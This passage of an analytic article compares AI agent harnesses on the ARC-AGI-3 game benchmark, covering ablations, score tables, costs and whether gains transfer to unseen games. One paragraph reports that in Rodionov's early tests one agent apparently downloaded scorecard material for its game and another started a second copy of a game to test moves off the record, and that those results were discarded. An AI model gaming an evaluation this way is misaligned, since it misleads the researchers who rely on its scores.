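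Of VISTA's components, notes are the most likely to be undervalued for this reason. Han and colleagues added them to a harness that already had compaction, which carried some of the model's conclusions forward, and the score rose by only 4 points. In Lencevicius's experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points when the harness did not retain the model's reasoning. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models, the games and the kind of notes all differed. But they fit the idea that notes matter most when the model has few other ways to remember.

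Lencevicius divided the gap between ARC Prize's two September harnesses into shares that had to add up to 100%. Removing the invitation to take notes accounted for −43%, so the shares for summaries and retained reasoning add up to 143%. He points out that the negative share inflates the other two.

Images in VISTA may help much more when the harness doesn't retain earlier information than when it does. At the lowest level of the ablation, switching from text to images came with a 34-point rise, though part of that may be due to Codex. When Han and colleagues replaced the images with text grids in the finished harness, the score stayed about the same.

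### Tests with other pictures and other games

Han and colleagues also varied how much they enlarged each frame, which is normally eightfold. At fourfold, the model did about as well with a quarter of the image tokens, but at twofold it did worse. Sixteenfold enlargement used more tokens and brought no improvement.

With the games redrawn in three dimensions, Sol still scored 84.12 using VISTA, but it needed 20,640 actions. That was more than twice as many as with flat pictures and more than the human reference.

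On GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, VISTA with Sol completed an average of 63.3% of the tasks over three runs. That was better than the benchmark's novice player, who was a single person. VISTA with Sol also exceeded the human median on the ten games of AI GameStore, where human players had only two minutes per game. These games paused while the model was thinking, so its slowness didn't count against it.

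These results don't show which of VISTA's tools were responsible, because Han and colleagues compared only the full system with minimal harnesses on these benchmarks.

### What the ablation can say about AVO

The test with text grids is the closest to AVO's set-up. VISTA needed only slightly more actions with text than with pictures, which fits NVIDIA's text-only result. The match isn't exact, however. Han and colleagues changed only the form of the observations, so Sol may still have been able to call up pictures with the inspection tool, whereas AVO's model received no images.

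Text grids would also have given AVO some of what VISTA's last two steps provide. A grid lists the colour of every cell, so a model that reads it doesn't need to enlarge a small marker or ask for exact pixel values. The model would still have no way to see boards that have dropped out of the context window.

NVIDIA doesn't say whether AVO could retrieve old boards during a game. A coding agent could do so with a plain text file, as *PRO-LONG* (2026) demonstrates on the same public games. Its agent can search a complete log of actions and board states with code. In one game, the agent wrote a script that replayed every logged action and checked whether its own simulation of the game predicted the recorded boards. With a limit of 500 actions, *PRO-LONG* reports results that match or exceed the best earlier ones at 4.2 to 5.8 times lower token cost. The paper also tests an agent with a log of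 only the last 25 actions and one with no log. A similar test of AVO would show what its memory contributed.

AVO may also have lacked an equivalent of GUIDE.md. In the kernel work, its knowledge base stayed fixed throughout a run. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the agent add its own findings, such as failed attempts and recurring patterns, as future work. NVIDIA could have built this before the August run, but its post doesn't mention it. Without such a file, AVO would have had to keep its understanding of a game in its conversation history or in whatever replaced that history when it grew too long.

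VISTA's results support NVIDIA's general view that an agent should preserve its progress outside a single context window. VISTA stored frames and notes outside the context window, so the model needed little of the game in context at once. Halving the context limit from 200,000 to 100,000 tokens lowered the score by only 0.4 points and roughly halved the number of tokens used. Raising the limit to 780,000 did not improve the score and increased token use to 105.7 million per game.

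The individual gains can't be assumed to apply to AVO, because the ablation used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done much worse than Opus 5 in the official harness. VISTA's tools may have helped Sol with things Opus 5 could already do by itself, and Han and colleagues published no step-by-step results for Opus 5. The model's own ability clearly matters a great deal. GLM-5.3 Flash finished 33 points behind Opus 5 even with the same harness and a higher limit of 3,000 actions per game.

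AVO did much worse on GPU code without its supervisor. But Opus 5, the right model for a comparison with AVO, got a perfect score on the public games with VISTA, which has no supervisor. A supervisor was therefore not necessary for that score.

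## Other agents on the same games, from Tycho to general coding tools

Tycho, a coding agent that can write its own simulation of each game, scored 100% on the public games before AVO did. It had done so with two different models by 29 July 2026, more than three weeks before NVIDIA's announcement. With Opus 5, Tycho took 6,641 actions, only 17 more than AVO.

NVIDIA chose not to build AVO's game-playing around such simulations, so the near-tie suggests that Opus 5 didn't need them to play efficiently.

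### How Tycho builds and uses a world model

In *Tycho* (2026), Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati divide the work between two roles. The actor plays the game and is the only one that can make a move. The builder writes an executable world model, a Python program that predicts what each action will do. The program has four required parts:

- **Start.** It reads the first frame of a level and sets up the positions of objects, counters and anything else it needs to track.
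- **Change.** It updates this state after an action.
- **Draw.** It turns the state back into a 64-by-64 grid, and can leave cells blank where it has no basis for a prediction.
- **Judge.** It decides whether the level is still running, won or lost.

The state can include things the screen doesn't show, such as a hidden counter or an off-screen part of the map. The program needs this hidden information because identical frames can lead to different results.

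A typical cycle goes as follows:

1. The harness saves every frame and action in a folder for that game.
2. The actor writes down what it believes about the rules and asks the builder to turn this into a program.
3. The harness tries to falsify the program by replaying the recorded moves through it. It reports where the predictions first differ from the real frames, and the builder revises the program.
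4. A search procedure tries out sequences of moves inside the program until it finds one that wins the level.
5. The actor plays the real moves one at a time. If a real frame differs from the prediction, Tycho stops suggesting the rest of the plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol's run on the last level of the game tu93 shows why the checks continue during play. The program had matched all the evidence so far when it predicted that the player could safely enter a cell occupied by an orange patrol, because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the patrol exploded instead of moving away. The builder added a rule for this, and the revised program reproduced all 168 recorded moves it was tested on. The search then found a 12-move route to the goal, and the actor followed it to the end.

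Tycho, like VISTA, keeps its long-term memory in files. Lehmann and colleagues write that they clear the conversation after each level, once the model has written a summary, while the notes, the program and the full record of play stay in the folder. ARC Prize's community leaderboard instead describes Tycho as keeping "one growing conversation per game".

### How much did the world model help?

Before running Opus 5, Lehmann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 at xhigh effort to compare four versions of Tycho, running each once on all 25 games.

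| Version | Score | Levels completed | Predicted frames that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07 | 157 | – |
| Actor writes the program itself | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% |
| Actor asks a builder when it wants one | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% |
| Harness calls the builder after failed predictions | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% |

The version with by far the most accurate programs came third. A program can predict every movement correctly without showing the player's goal. In the game sk48, the version with a builder on request had an accurate simulation but never worked out the goal. It planned for several wrong goals, took 314 actions and completed no levels, while the version with automatic repairs completed all eight.

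Without a world model, Opus 4.8 scored 79.07% in Tycho, compared with about 5% on the same games in the official harness. Most of Tycho's gain with this model therefore came from something other than the world model. That version still had the complete record of play, kept notes in files and could run Python, and it used xhigh effort instead of high. A looser action limit can't explain the gain, because Tycho, like the official harness, stopped at five times the human number of actions per level.

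The researchers also gave the third version to two stronger models. Opus 5 at xhigh effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort both scored 100.00, and Sol took 7,766 actions. About 60% of Sol's moves matched a plan from Tycho's search procedure, compared with only about 18% of Opus 5's. These figures exclude any search code the models wrote themselves, but they suggest that Opus 5 relied on Tycho's planner much less than Sol did. That may be why AVO could match Opus 5's action count without a planner.

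In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models, running each version three times. Every version averaged at least 98.68, including the one without a world model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, a world model reduced the number of actions by about 2% to 6%. The Claude models almost never built one unless the harness required it. When it did, they used 6% to 14% fewer actions than without one.

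The repeated runs also give a better idea of how much action totals vary by chance. One model's totals in the same version ranged from 6,509 to 6,952, so the 17-action difference between AVO and Tycho could easily be due to chance.

### Rodionov's four agents

The best test of what a coding agent needs for these games comes from Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET, an AI organisation. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex. Each had the requirements of the one before it and one more:

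1. The **textual** agent had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
2. The **executable** agent also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
3. The **simplification** agent also received regular requests to replace special cases with general rules. When several explanations fit a few observations, the simplest is often the most likely to hold on later levels.
4. The **verification** agent also had to reproduce the recorded frames exactly. It received templates for its program and tools for checking it.

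All four could write and run code. The textual agent could use a short script to solve a problem, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator.

Rodionov ran each agent once on every public game with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at high and xhigh effort, and later tested two of the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
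| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh (updated agents) | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max (updated agents) | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

Requiring a simulator helped in only one of the four settings with the older models. With GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both effort levels, perhaps because the agent spent effort maintaining the program instead of playing. Asking the agent to simplify helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest, where it may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

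The verification agent did best in every row. With the older models, it also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual agent. We can't credit its advantage to the checks alone, because it also received templates and other tools.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The verification agent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.76 on the game r11l, but 85.93 at the lower effort. A better run on that game could have added almost four points to its average, which is more than its lead over the textual agent.

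With GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the textual agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human reference. A strong enough model therefore didn't need a maintained simulator, scheduled simplification or exact verification to finish the public set, though verification reduced the total to 7,758 actions.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Averaged over the four agents, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added about 24 points at either effort level, and raising effort from high to xhigh added about 14 points with either model. GPT-6 Astra gained only 4.5 points from the same increase in effort in ARC Prize's minimal harness, so effort may explain more of the gap between Opus 5's official score and AVO's than Astra's gain suggests.

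### Changing the model inside one harness

The model appears to have an even larger effect in Rodionov's headline scores, but those scores come from two different agents. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported 41% with GPT-5.4 and 58% with GPT-5.5 in May, using the original agent at high effort. The 99% score with GPT-5.6 Sol came from the updated verification agent at xhigh effort.

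The table below pairs scores from the same harness, or nearly the same one.

| Harness | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's original agent, high effort | GPT-5.4: 41.29 | GPT-5.5: 58.12 | 16.8 |
| Rodionov's verification agent, xhigh | GPT-5.4: 53.72 | GPT-5.5: 74.78 | 21.1 |
| Rodionov's verification agent, later versions, xhigh | GPT-5.5: 82.01 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 98.97 | 17.0 |
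| NOOA | GPT-5.5: 50.22 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85.13 | 34.9 |
| Tycho, builder on request, xhigh | Opus 4.8: 88.49 | Opus 5: 100.00 | 11.5 |
| Official harness, high | Opus 4.8: about 5 | Opus 5: 40.68 | about 36 |

The third row is a slightly less controlled comparison than the second, because Rodionov also had to update Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and added a rule that blocked pointless moves after a loss. The rise from 74.78 to 82.01 with GPT-5.5 came either from chance or from changes to the harness, including a prompt that told a struggling agent to look for evidence it had missed. In the first row, Rodionov counted runs that service failures or subscription limits had cut short, which probably lowered both scores.

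NOOA, NVIDIA's other agent, writes reusable Python helpers and saves what it learns in memory or text files. Switching to a newer model raised its score by 35 points, more than the difference between any two of Rodionov's four agents in the same setting.

The last two rows show that how much a harness adds to a score depends on the model. Going from Opus 4.8 in the official harness to Opus 5 in Tycho adds about 95 points. The harness appears to contribute about 84 of them and the model 11 if the harness changes first, but 59 and 36 if the model changes first. (The change of harness here includes the change from high to xhigh effort.) Part of the reason is that no score can exceed 100, so a stronger model leaves less for a harness to add. Likewise, the 59 points between Opus 5's official public score and AVO's 100% are the gain for Opus 5 specifically. With Opus 4.8, AVO might have added more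 and still finished with a lower score.

### Strands and Prime Agent

Two general-purpose coding tools came close to AVO's score with much less visible game-specific machinery. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, scored 99.95% with Opus 5 and completed every level. A small program writes the current board to one file and adds it to a log of the whole game. Opus 5 searches the log with ordinary commands, runs scripts and writes its next moves to a third file, and the program plays them.

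The published code creates a new agent for each round, so information carries over only through the log, other files and whatever the program puts in the next prompt.

Strands Agents presents this as the same minimal harness that developers use in production. The toolkit is the same, but the code that connects it to the games follows PRO-LONG, which researchers had already tested on those games. Strands Agents measures its gain from Opus 5's official 30.16%, as NVIDIA does in its subtitle. The gain is 59 points when measured from the public-set score of 40.68%, almost the same as AVO's.

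The Prime Agent harness gives a model a Python session that stays open, lets it delegate work to other agents, and saves notes and skills. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied only an interface to the games and a prompt adapted from PRO-LONG. They write that the harness raises the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. They don't name the model beside that claim, but it was apparently Opus 5, the only model with an official score of about 30% at the time.

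The 30% is an official result, not a matched test without Prime Agent. Karten and colleagues had run Claude Code and Codex on the games, but their scores were lower than the published ones, so they used official results for comparison. They acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. If the model was Opus 5, the gain on the public games was about 55 points, not 65.

Like AVO, Prime Agent writes GPU code. It performed about as well on this task as the AI companies' own coding tools, while using fewer tokens. A harness that greatly improves play in unfamiliar games may therefore add little to performance on a task that coding agents already handle well.

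A later test holds the model fixed. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over a long series of tasks, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of a series of ARC-AGI-3 levels alone and 65.8% with Prime Agent. Wiping what Prime Agent had stored from earlier tasks didn't change the result, so the gain came from how the agent played, not from knowledge it had built up on those tasks. Memory within a game may still matter.

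### Why some agents scored so low

In May, ARC Prize adapted an agent called OpenClaw to the games. The agent had memory and could run code, as many of the best systems can, but with Claude Opus 4.7 it scored 5.2% at a cost of $2,912. Those two features are clearly not enough for a high score.

The model was probably part of the reason, since Opus 4.7 scored only 0.18% in the official test. But the even older Opus 4.6 scored 43.9% in TELL, an agent that holds a single conversation and saves confirmed knowledge in a text file. The same model scored 12.3% in a-evolve, a more elaborate system with several agents and nine skills learned from earlier game logs. TELL also cost about a quarter as much as a-evolve.

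Continual Harness scored 20.5% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays, a method Prime Agent later adopted. Prime Agent scored 75 points higher, but the gap can't be attributed to its other features, because it almost certainly used a different model.

The table lists these systems and some others on the public games. In Ryan Brown's Retrodict, a proposed rule must explain the recorded history before the agent uses moves on it. OPINE-World has one agent play while another writes and tests a simulation. Schema also tests and plans with programs. The table also includes Ashpreet Bedi's agent, described in *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026).

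| System | Model | Effort | Score | Stated cost | Date (2026) | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Opus 5 | xhigh | 100.00% | $2,986 | 29 July | Yes |
| Tycho | GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 100.00% | about $4,880 | 29 July | Yes |
| AVO | Opus 5 | Not published | 100.00% | – | 21 August | Yes |
| Bedi's agent | GPT-5.6 | – | 100.00% | – | 25 August | Yes |
| Strands | Opus 5 | – | 99.95% | – | After AVO | Yes |
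| Retrodict | Not listed | – | 99.9% | $654 | 19 July | Yes |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | – | 98.98% | – | July | Yes |
| Rodionov's verification agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 98.97% | $400 | 15 July | Yes |
| Prime Agent | Apparently Opus 5 | – | 95.5% | – | August | Yes |
| NOOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 85.1% | $332 | 9 July | Yes |
| OPINE-World | Opus 4.8 | – | 78.4% | $1,040 | 1 July | Yes |
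| TELL | Opus 4.6 | – | 43.9% | $1,406 | 9 April | Yes |
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 20.5% | $774 | 18 June | Yes |
| a-evolve | Opus 4.6 | – | 12.3% | $5,300 | 9 April | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Opus 4.7 | – | 5.2% | $2,912 | 15 May | No, ARC Prize's own entry |

Some of the self-reported results, including Tycho's and the 100% from Bedi's agent, have official scorecards. ARC Prize's server calculates the score on a scorecard from the agent's moves, but ARC Prize doesn't supervise how the agent found those moves.

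### What separates the high scores from the low ones

Among the systems in the table whose models are known, every one that scored above 90% used Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 for at least some games. The same models did far worse without a good harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and between 85% and 100% in Tycho, NOOA, VISTA and Rodionov's agents. In the summer of 2026, scoring above 90% seems to have required both a strong model and a good harness.

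The high-scoring harnesses whose workings are public all keep an exact record of the game outside the conversation and let the model go back to it. Most also let the model run code on that record, although VISTA with Opus 5 scored highly without doing so. They differ on nearly everything else, including their use of pictures and simulations and the number of agents.

Timing is a large confound in this comparison. Harnesses and models both improved between April and August, and developers borrowed from one another, with Strands and Prime Agent drawing on PRO-LONG and AVO drawing on VISTA. A later system could therefore start with a better model and with ideas others had already tested on the same 25 games.

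Developers also counted their attempts differently. Tycho's scores come from one run per game. Schema's developers first used Opus 4.8, replayed the games that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the better result for each. Lehmann and colleagues point out that this can't lower a score. PRO-LONG's score with Fable 5 rose from 94.6% to 97.4% after its developers reran some games and kept the better results.

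The costs are even less comparable. Rodionov ran the agents on ChatGPT subscriptions, which may explain the $400 on the leaderboard. Lehmann and colleagues put the same run at about $2,720 at list prices, or perhaps $13,600 for someone paying by the token, because Rodionov had found that caching saved much less when paying that way. They also estimate $12,400 to $15,200 for OPINE-World, which the leaderboard lists at $1,040. The ranking by cost could change completely if every run were priced the same way.

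However, models became much cheaper to use. In November, Tycho with GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% in 6,626 actions for about $31, roughly a hundredth of the cost of its Opus 5 run. The model, its prices and the harness had all changed, so the saving can't be attributed to better software alone.

Prior knowledge of the games is harder to rule out. Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho on five of the 25 games, and its prompts tell the model that parts of the screen may show game information such as lives or timers. In Bedi's project, the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Much of that score could have come from GPT-5.6's discoveries.

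An agent may also find such help without its developers' knowledge. In Rodionov's early tests, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game it was playing. Another apparently started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded the affected results, removed the games' names from everything the agent could see, and blocked web searches and second copies.

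## Whether the gains hold on unseen games

AVO, VISTA, Tycho and the other high-scoring agents got their results on the 25 public games. Those results might not carry over to new games, because developers can study the public games and fit a harness to them, even without meaning to. Models released after March 2026 may also have had the public games in their training data.

A harness fitted to the public games would lose some of its advantage on other games. A model trained on the public games would probably do better on them in any harness, so training could have raised both Opus 5's 40.68% in the official harness and AVO's 100%, leaving the gap between them much the same. Training could also have widened the gap if a better harness gave the model more chances to use what it had learned from those games.

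Han and colleagues concede that hidden games would be a stronger test of whether VISTA generalises. Their warning about training data also applies to the browser games and picture puzzles on which VISTA did well, because those benchmarks were public before the models came out. Rodionov writes that the results with GPT-5.6 Sol "indicate public-set saturation only". Sol is newer than the public games, and Rodionov did not test any of the agents on hidden ones.

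Training on the games can't explain all the gains, though. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.4 for the launch of ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI had finished the model before most of the games came out. Only three, ls20, ft09 and vc33, had been available earlier, in a preview. Rodionov's verification agent scored 53.72 with GPT-5.4. Three perfect games would account for only 12 of those points, so the agent must have earned at least 41 on games that GPT-5.4 could hardly have trained on. People may still have fitted the harness to the games.

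### The Duke harness

To check this before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access only to the games ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes one harness, built by a team at Duke University, that let the model run Python code on a game's history and retrieve only what it needed, so that old frames didn't fill the context window. On the three games the team knew, the model with this harness needed about as many actions as people did.

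On the full set, the harnesses tended to do either very well or very badly. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

That conclusion is too strong. The Duke team had not seen tr87 either, so the 97.1% is also a gain on an unseen game. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have trained on the game, since it came out before the launch. The two results show that the harness transferred unevenly, but the average gain could still be large. If a harness raised half of the new games from 0% to 97% and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by about 48 points.

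The actual average is unknown because ARC Prize gives scores for only these two games. It also doesn't say how many runs it made or how the variant of tr87 differed from the released version.

bp35 is a poor test of transfer because it may have been too hard for Opus 4.6. Only 2 of 14 human testers solved it. Opus 5 later finished it inside VISTA, in fewer actions than the human reference. To show that a harness loses its advantage on unseen games, ARC Prize would have to compare seen and unseen games of similar difficulty.

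NVIDIA's team could have studied all 25 games before AVO's run, so its 100% score is comparable to the Duke harness's results on its three known games, not those on tr87 and bp35.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The best evidence on unseen games came in early September 2026, when ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model has to rely on what it chose to write down. One of Astra's notes from the game s5i5 read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms.

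The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI had also turned on in its July test. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning, but the model can use it in later turns.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
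| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

In each row, the model, games, effort setting and tester are the same, and the adapter adds at least 36 points. This comparison is much better controlled than the one between AVO's 100% and Opus 5's 30%. It shows that a harness can greatly raise scores on games that neither the public nor the harness's designers at OpenAI could study.

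Effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness but hardly any in the adapter, where the six scores are within 3.2 points of one another. One semi-private game is worth about 1.8 points, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the order of the adapter scores could easily be due to chance.

In the bottom row, if the "none" setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve. Most of the 61.5-point gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Lencevicius's experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash also suggests that compaction matters, since replacing truncation with summaries closed most of the gap there.

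Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Perhaps a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and with only one run per setting, the difference may be due to chance.

The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Overall, its runs were about 3.7 times as fast. Every run in the table cost more than $10,000, the maximum ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a semi-private run, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception.

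At max effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

### Why the Astra test doesn't settle the question for AVO

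Astra is a much stronger player than Opus 5. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness, while Opus 5 scored 30.16% in the similar official harness in July. Opus 5 might gain less from the adapter than Astra did, because a memory feature is most useful to a model that has worked out something worth remembering. Or it might gain more, because it has more room to improve.

The adapter is also a different harness from AVO. It has no supervisor, no interface modelled on VISTA and no tools for inspecting a game. OpenAI built the adapter's memory features for general use rather than by testing them on the 25 public games, so little in it could have been fitted to those games, and it's not surprising that it worked on others. The worry about AVO is that its interface drew on a design that researchers had tested and refined on the games it then played.

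The Astra test makes it more likely that the part of AVO's gain that comes from better memory would hold on unseen games. It provides little evidence about whether the rest would.

ARC Prize came closer to testing a harness like AVO when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, which lets a model use code to search the full record of a game. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For the public game tu93, it began with a maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. But ARC Prize did not publish a score for these runs. A score on the semi-private games would have been especially useful, because researchers had already tested PRO-LONG on the public ones.

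The semi-private games may also no longer be fully unseen. Each official test risks leaking them, and ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. A leak would probably have helped Astra in both harnesses, so it would cast more doubt on the 99.9% than on the difference between the two columns. Training on many similar games would raise the same problem even without a leak.

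### Is the Standard harness the official harness of July?

The Standard harness appears to be essentially the July harness under a new name, although ARC Prize doesn't say so. Both are minimal, provide no tools and carry the model's visible replies forward. The September version that Lencevicius ran also dropped the oldest turns at the same limit as the July harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes all ARC-AGI-3 results as coming from either the Standard or the Provider Adapter harness, and Opus 5's July score presumably belongs under Standard.

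The dispute that The Decoder reported leaves open whether ARC Prize's connection to Claude preserved Opus 5's reasoning between turns. If it did, the 30.16% result came from a setup somewhere between the two harnesses.

ARC Prize introduced the two labels with the Astra results, about five weeks after OpenAI published its test of the two memory settings. In ARC Prize's view, scores under one label show how models compare under identical conditions, and scores under the other show how well each model does with its own company's memory features.

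Many readers saw only the higher of Astra's two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the plain harness. The fair comparison is on the plain harness, where Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. At max effort, the newer model added about 55 points and the adapter another 36.

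The same article then repeats the kind of mistake it had just corrected. It says NVIDIA took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but doesn't mention that the two results came from different games.

### Models released after Opus 5

Several later models came close to a perfect official score. The table lists a selection of results from ARC Prize, with scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for comparison.

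| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | – |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
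| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize promised in September to report scores from both harnesses and label them clearly, but this list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The GPT-6 score matches Astra's best adapter score, so the list probably shows each model's best result. If so, the scores above 96% most likely came from the adapter too, though ARC Prize doesn't confirm this.

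Without the labels, some of the differences are impossible to interpret. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet may be far better at interactive games, or ARC Prize may have tested the two in different harnesses.

The most important entry for AVO is also the oldest, Opus 5's 30.16% from July. ARC Prize still lists that score and apparently never ran the model with the adapter. Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score. Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can't be used to predict how Opus 5 would do with the adapter either. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which does about as well as Opus 5 on those puzzles, scored 35%, while Sonnet 5.5, which does worse on them, scored 72%.

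By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97% on games the public can't see. ARC Prize doesn't use harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 in its official tests, so these models didn't need anything like AVO or VISTA. Opus 5 may still have needed such a harness, since it is an older model.

### How AVO could get a verified score

ARC Prize may select exceptional open-source entries from its community leaderboard and test them itself on the semi-private games. Unlike the prize competition, these tests allow calls to commercial models, so a system could use Opus 5.

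NVIDIA would have to give ARC Prize its full code to audit, and the system would have to start from a single notebook, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. NVIDIA has published neither AVO's code nor its cost.

To accept a new ARC-AGI-3 result, ARC Prize also requires the public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other. A system that scores 100% on the public games would therefore need at least 85% on the semi-private ones.

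VISTA is in a better position because Han and colleagues have released its code. But they allowed it up to 48 hours per game, so they would have to show that it can work much faster.

### The Kaggle competition

ARC Prize's 2026 competition on Kaggle, a data-science platform, tests agents on the fully private games. Competitors can develop their agents on the public games but never see the private ones. Comparing an agent's scores on the two sets would show directly how well its design transfers to unseen games.

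However, the computing limits rule out Opus 5 and every other model that runs only on its company's servers, so the competition tests much weaker systems than AVO. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes for this track, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

An earlier, smaller contest shows how hard hidden games were at first. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize released three games and kept three others back for scoring. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it used a small neural network to learn which actions would change the picture, and explored as widely as it could in search of a solution.

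In the 2026 competition, ARC Prize awarded a first round of milestone prizes, totaling $37,500, to the leading open-source entries at the end of June. It described the winners' methods but did not give their scores.

| Place | Entry | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Duck (Tufa Labs) | Qwen 3.6 27B | Writes and runs Python; can view the board as an image, as text or in segments |
| 2 | Reki | Gemma-4-31B | Looks at images of recent frames and plans one to four actions at a time |
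| 3 | forge (Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad) | Gemma-4-31B | Similar to Reki, with optional tools for comparing possible actions |

The Duck drops its oldest messages when the conversation gets too long, much as ARC Prize's own harness does. It could still do well, perhaps because the model can also store information in its Python session.

Reki keeps a set of reflections, which it updates about every ten steps. It also has fixed rules for clicking. When it has to guess, it prefers small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons, and it stops clicking on a type of object that never responds. These rules are fairly general, but ARC Prize regards this sort of advice as human preparation for this particular benchmark.

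Two of the winners found that, at least with small models, an elaborate harness didn't help on hidden games. Tufa Labs reported that its model played worse with hand-made tools, and that its gains came from images and better models. Murad's best run had all of forge's optional components switched off.

Murad also said that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. This is one competitor's remark about a weak model, and Murad gave no figures. But Murad had seen the same agent's results on both the public games and the leaderboard games, and nobody has reported both for AVO.

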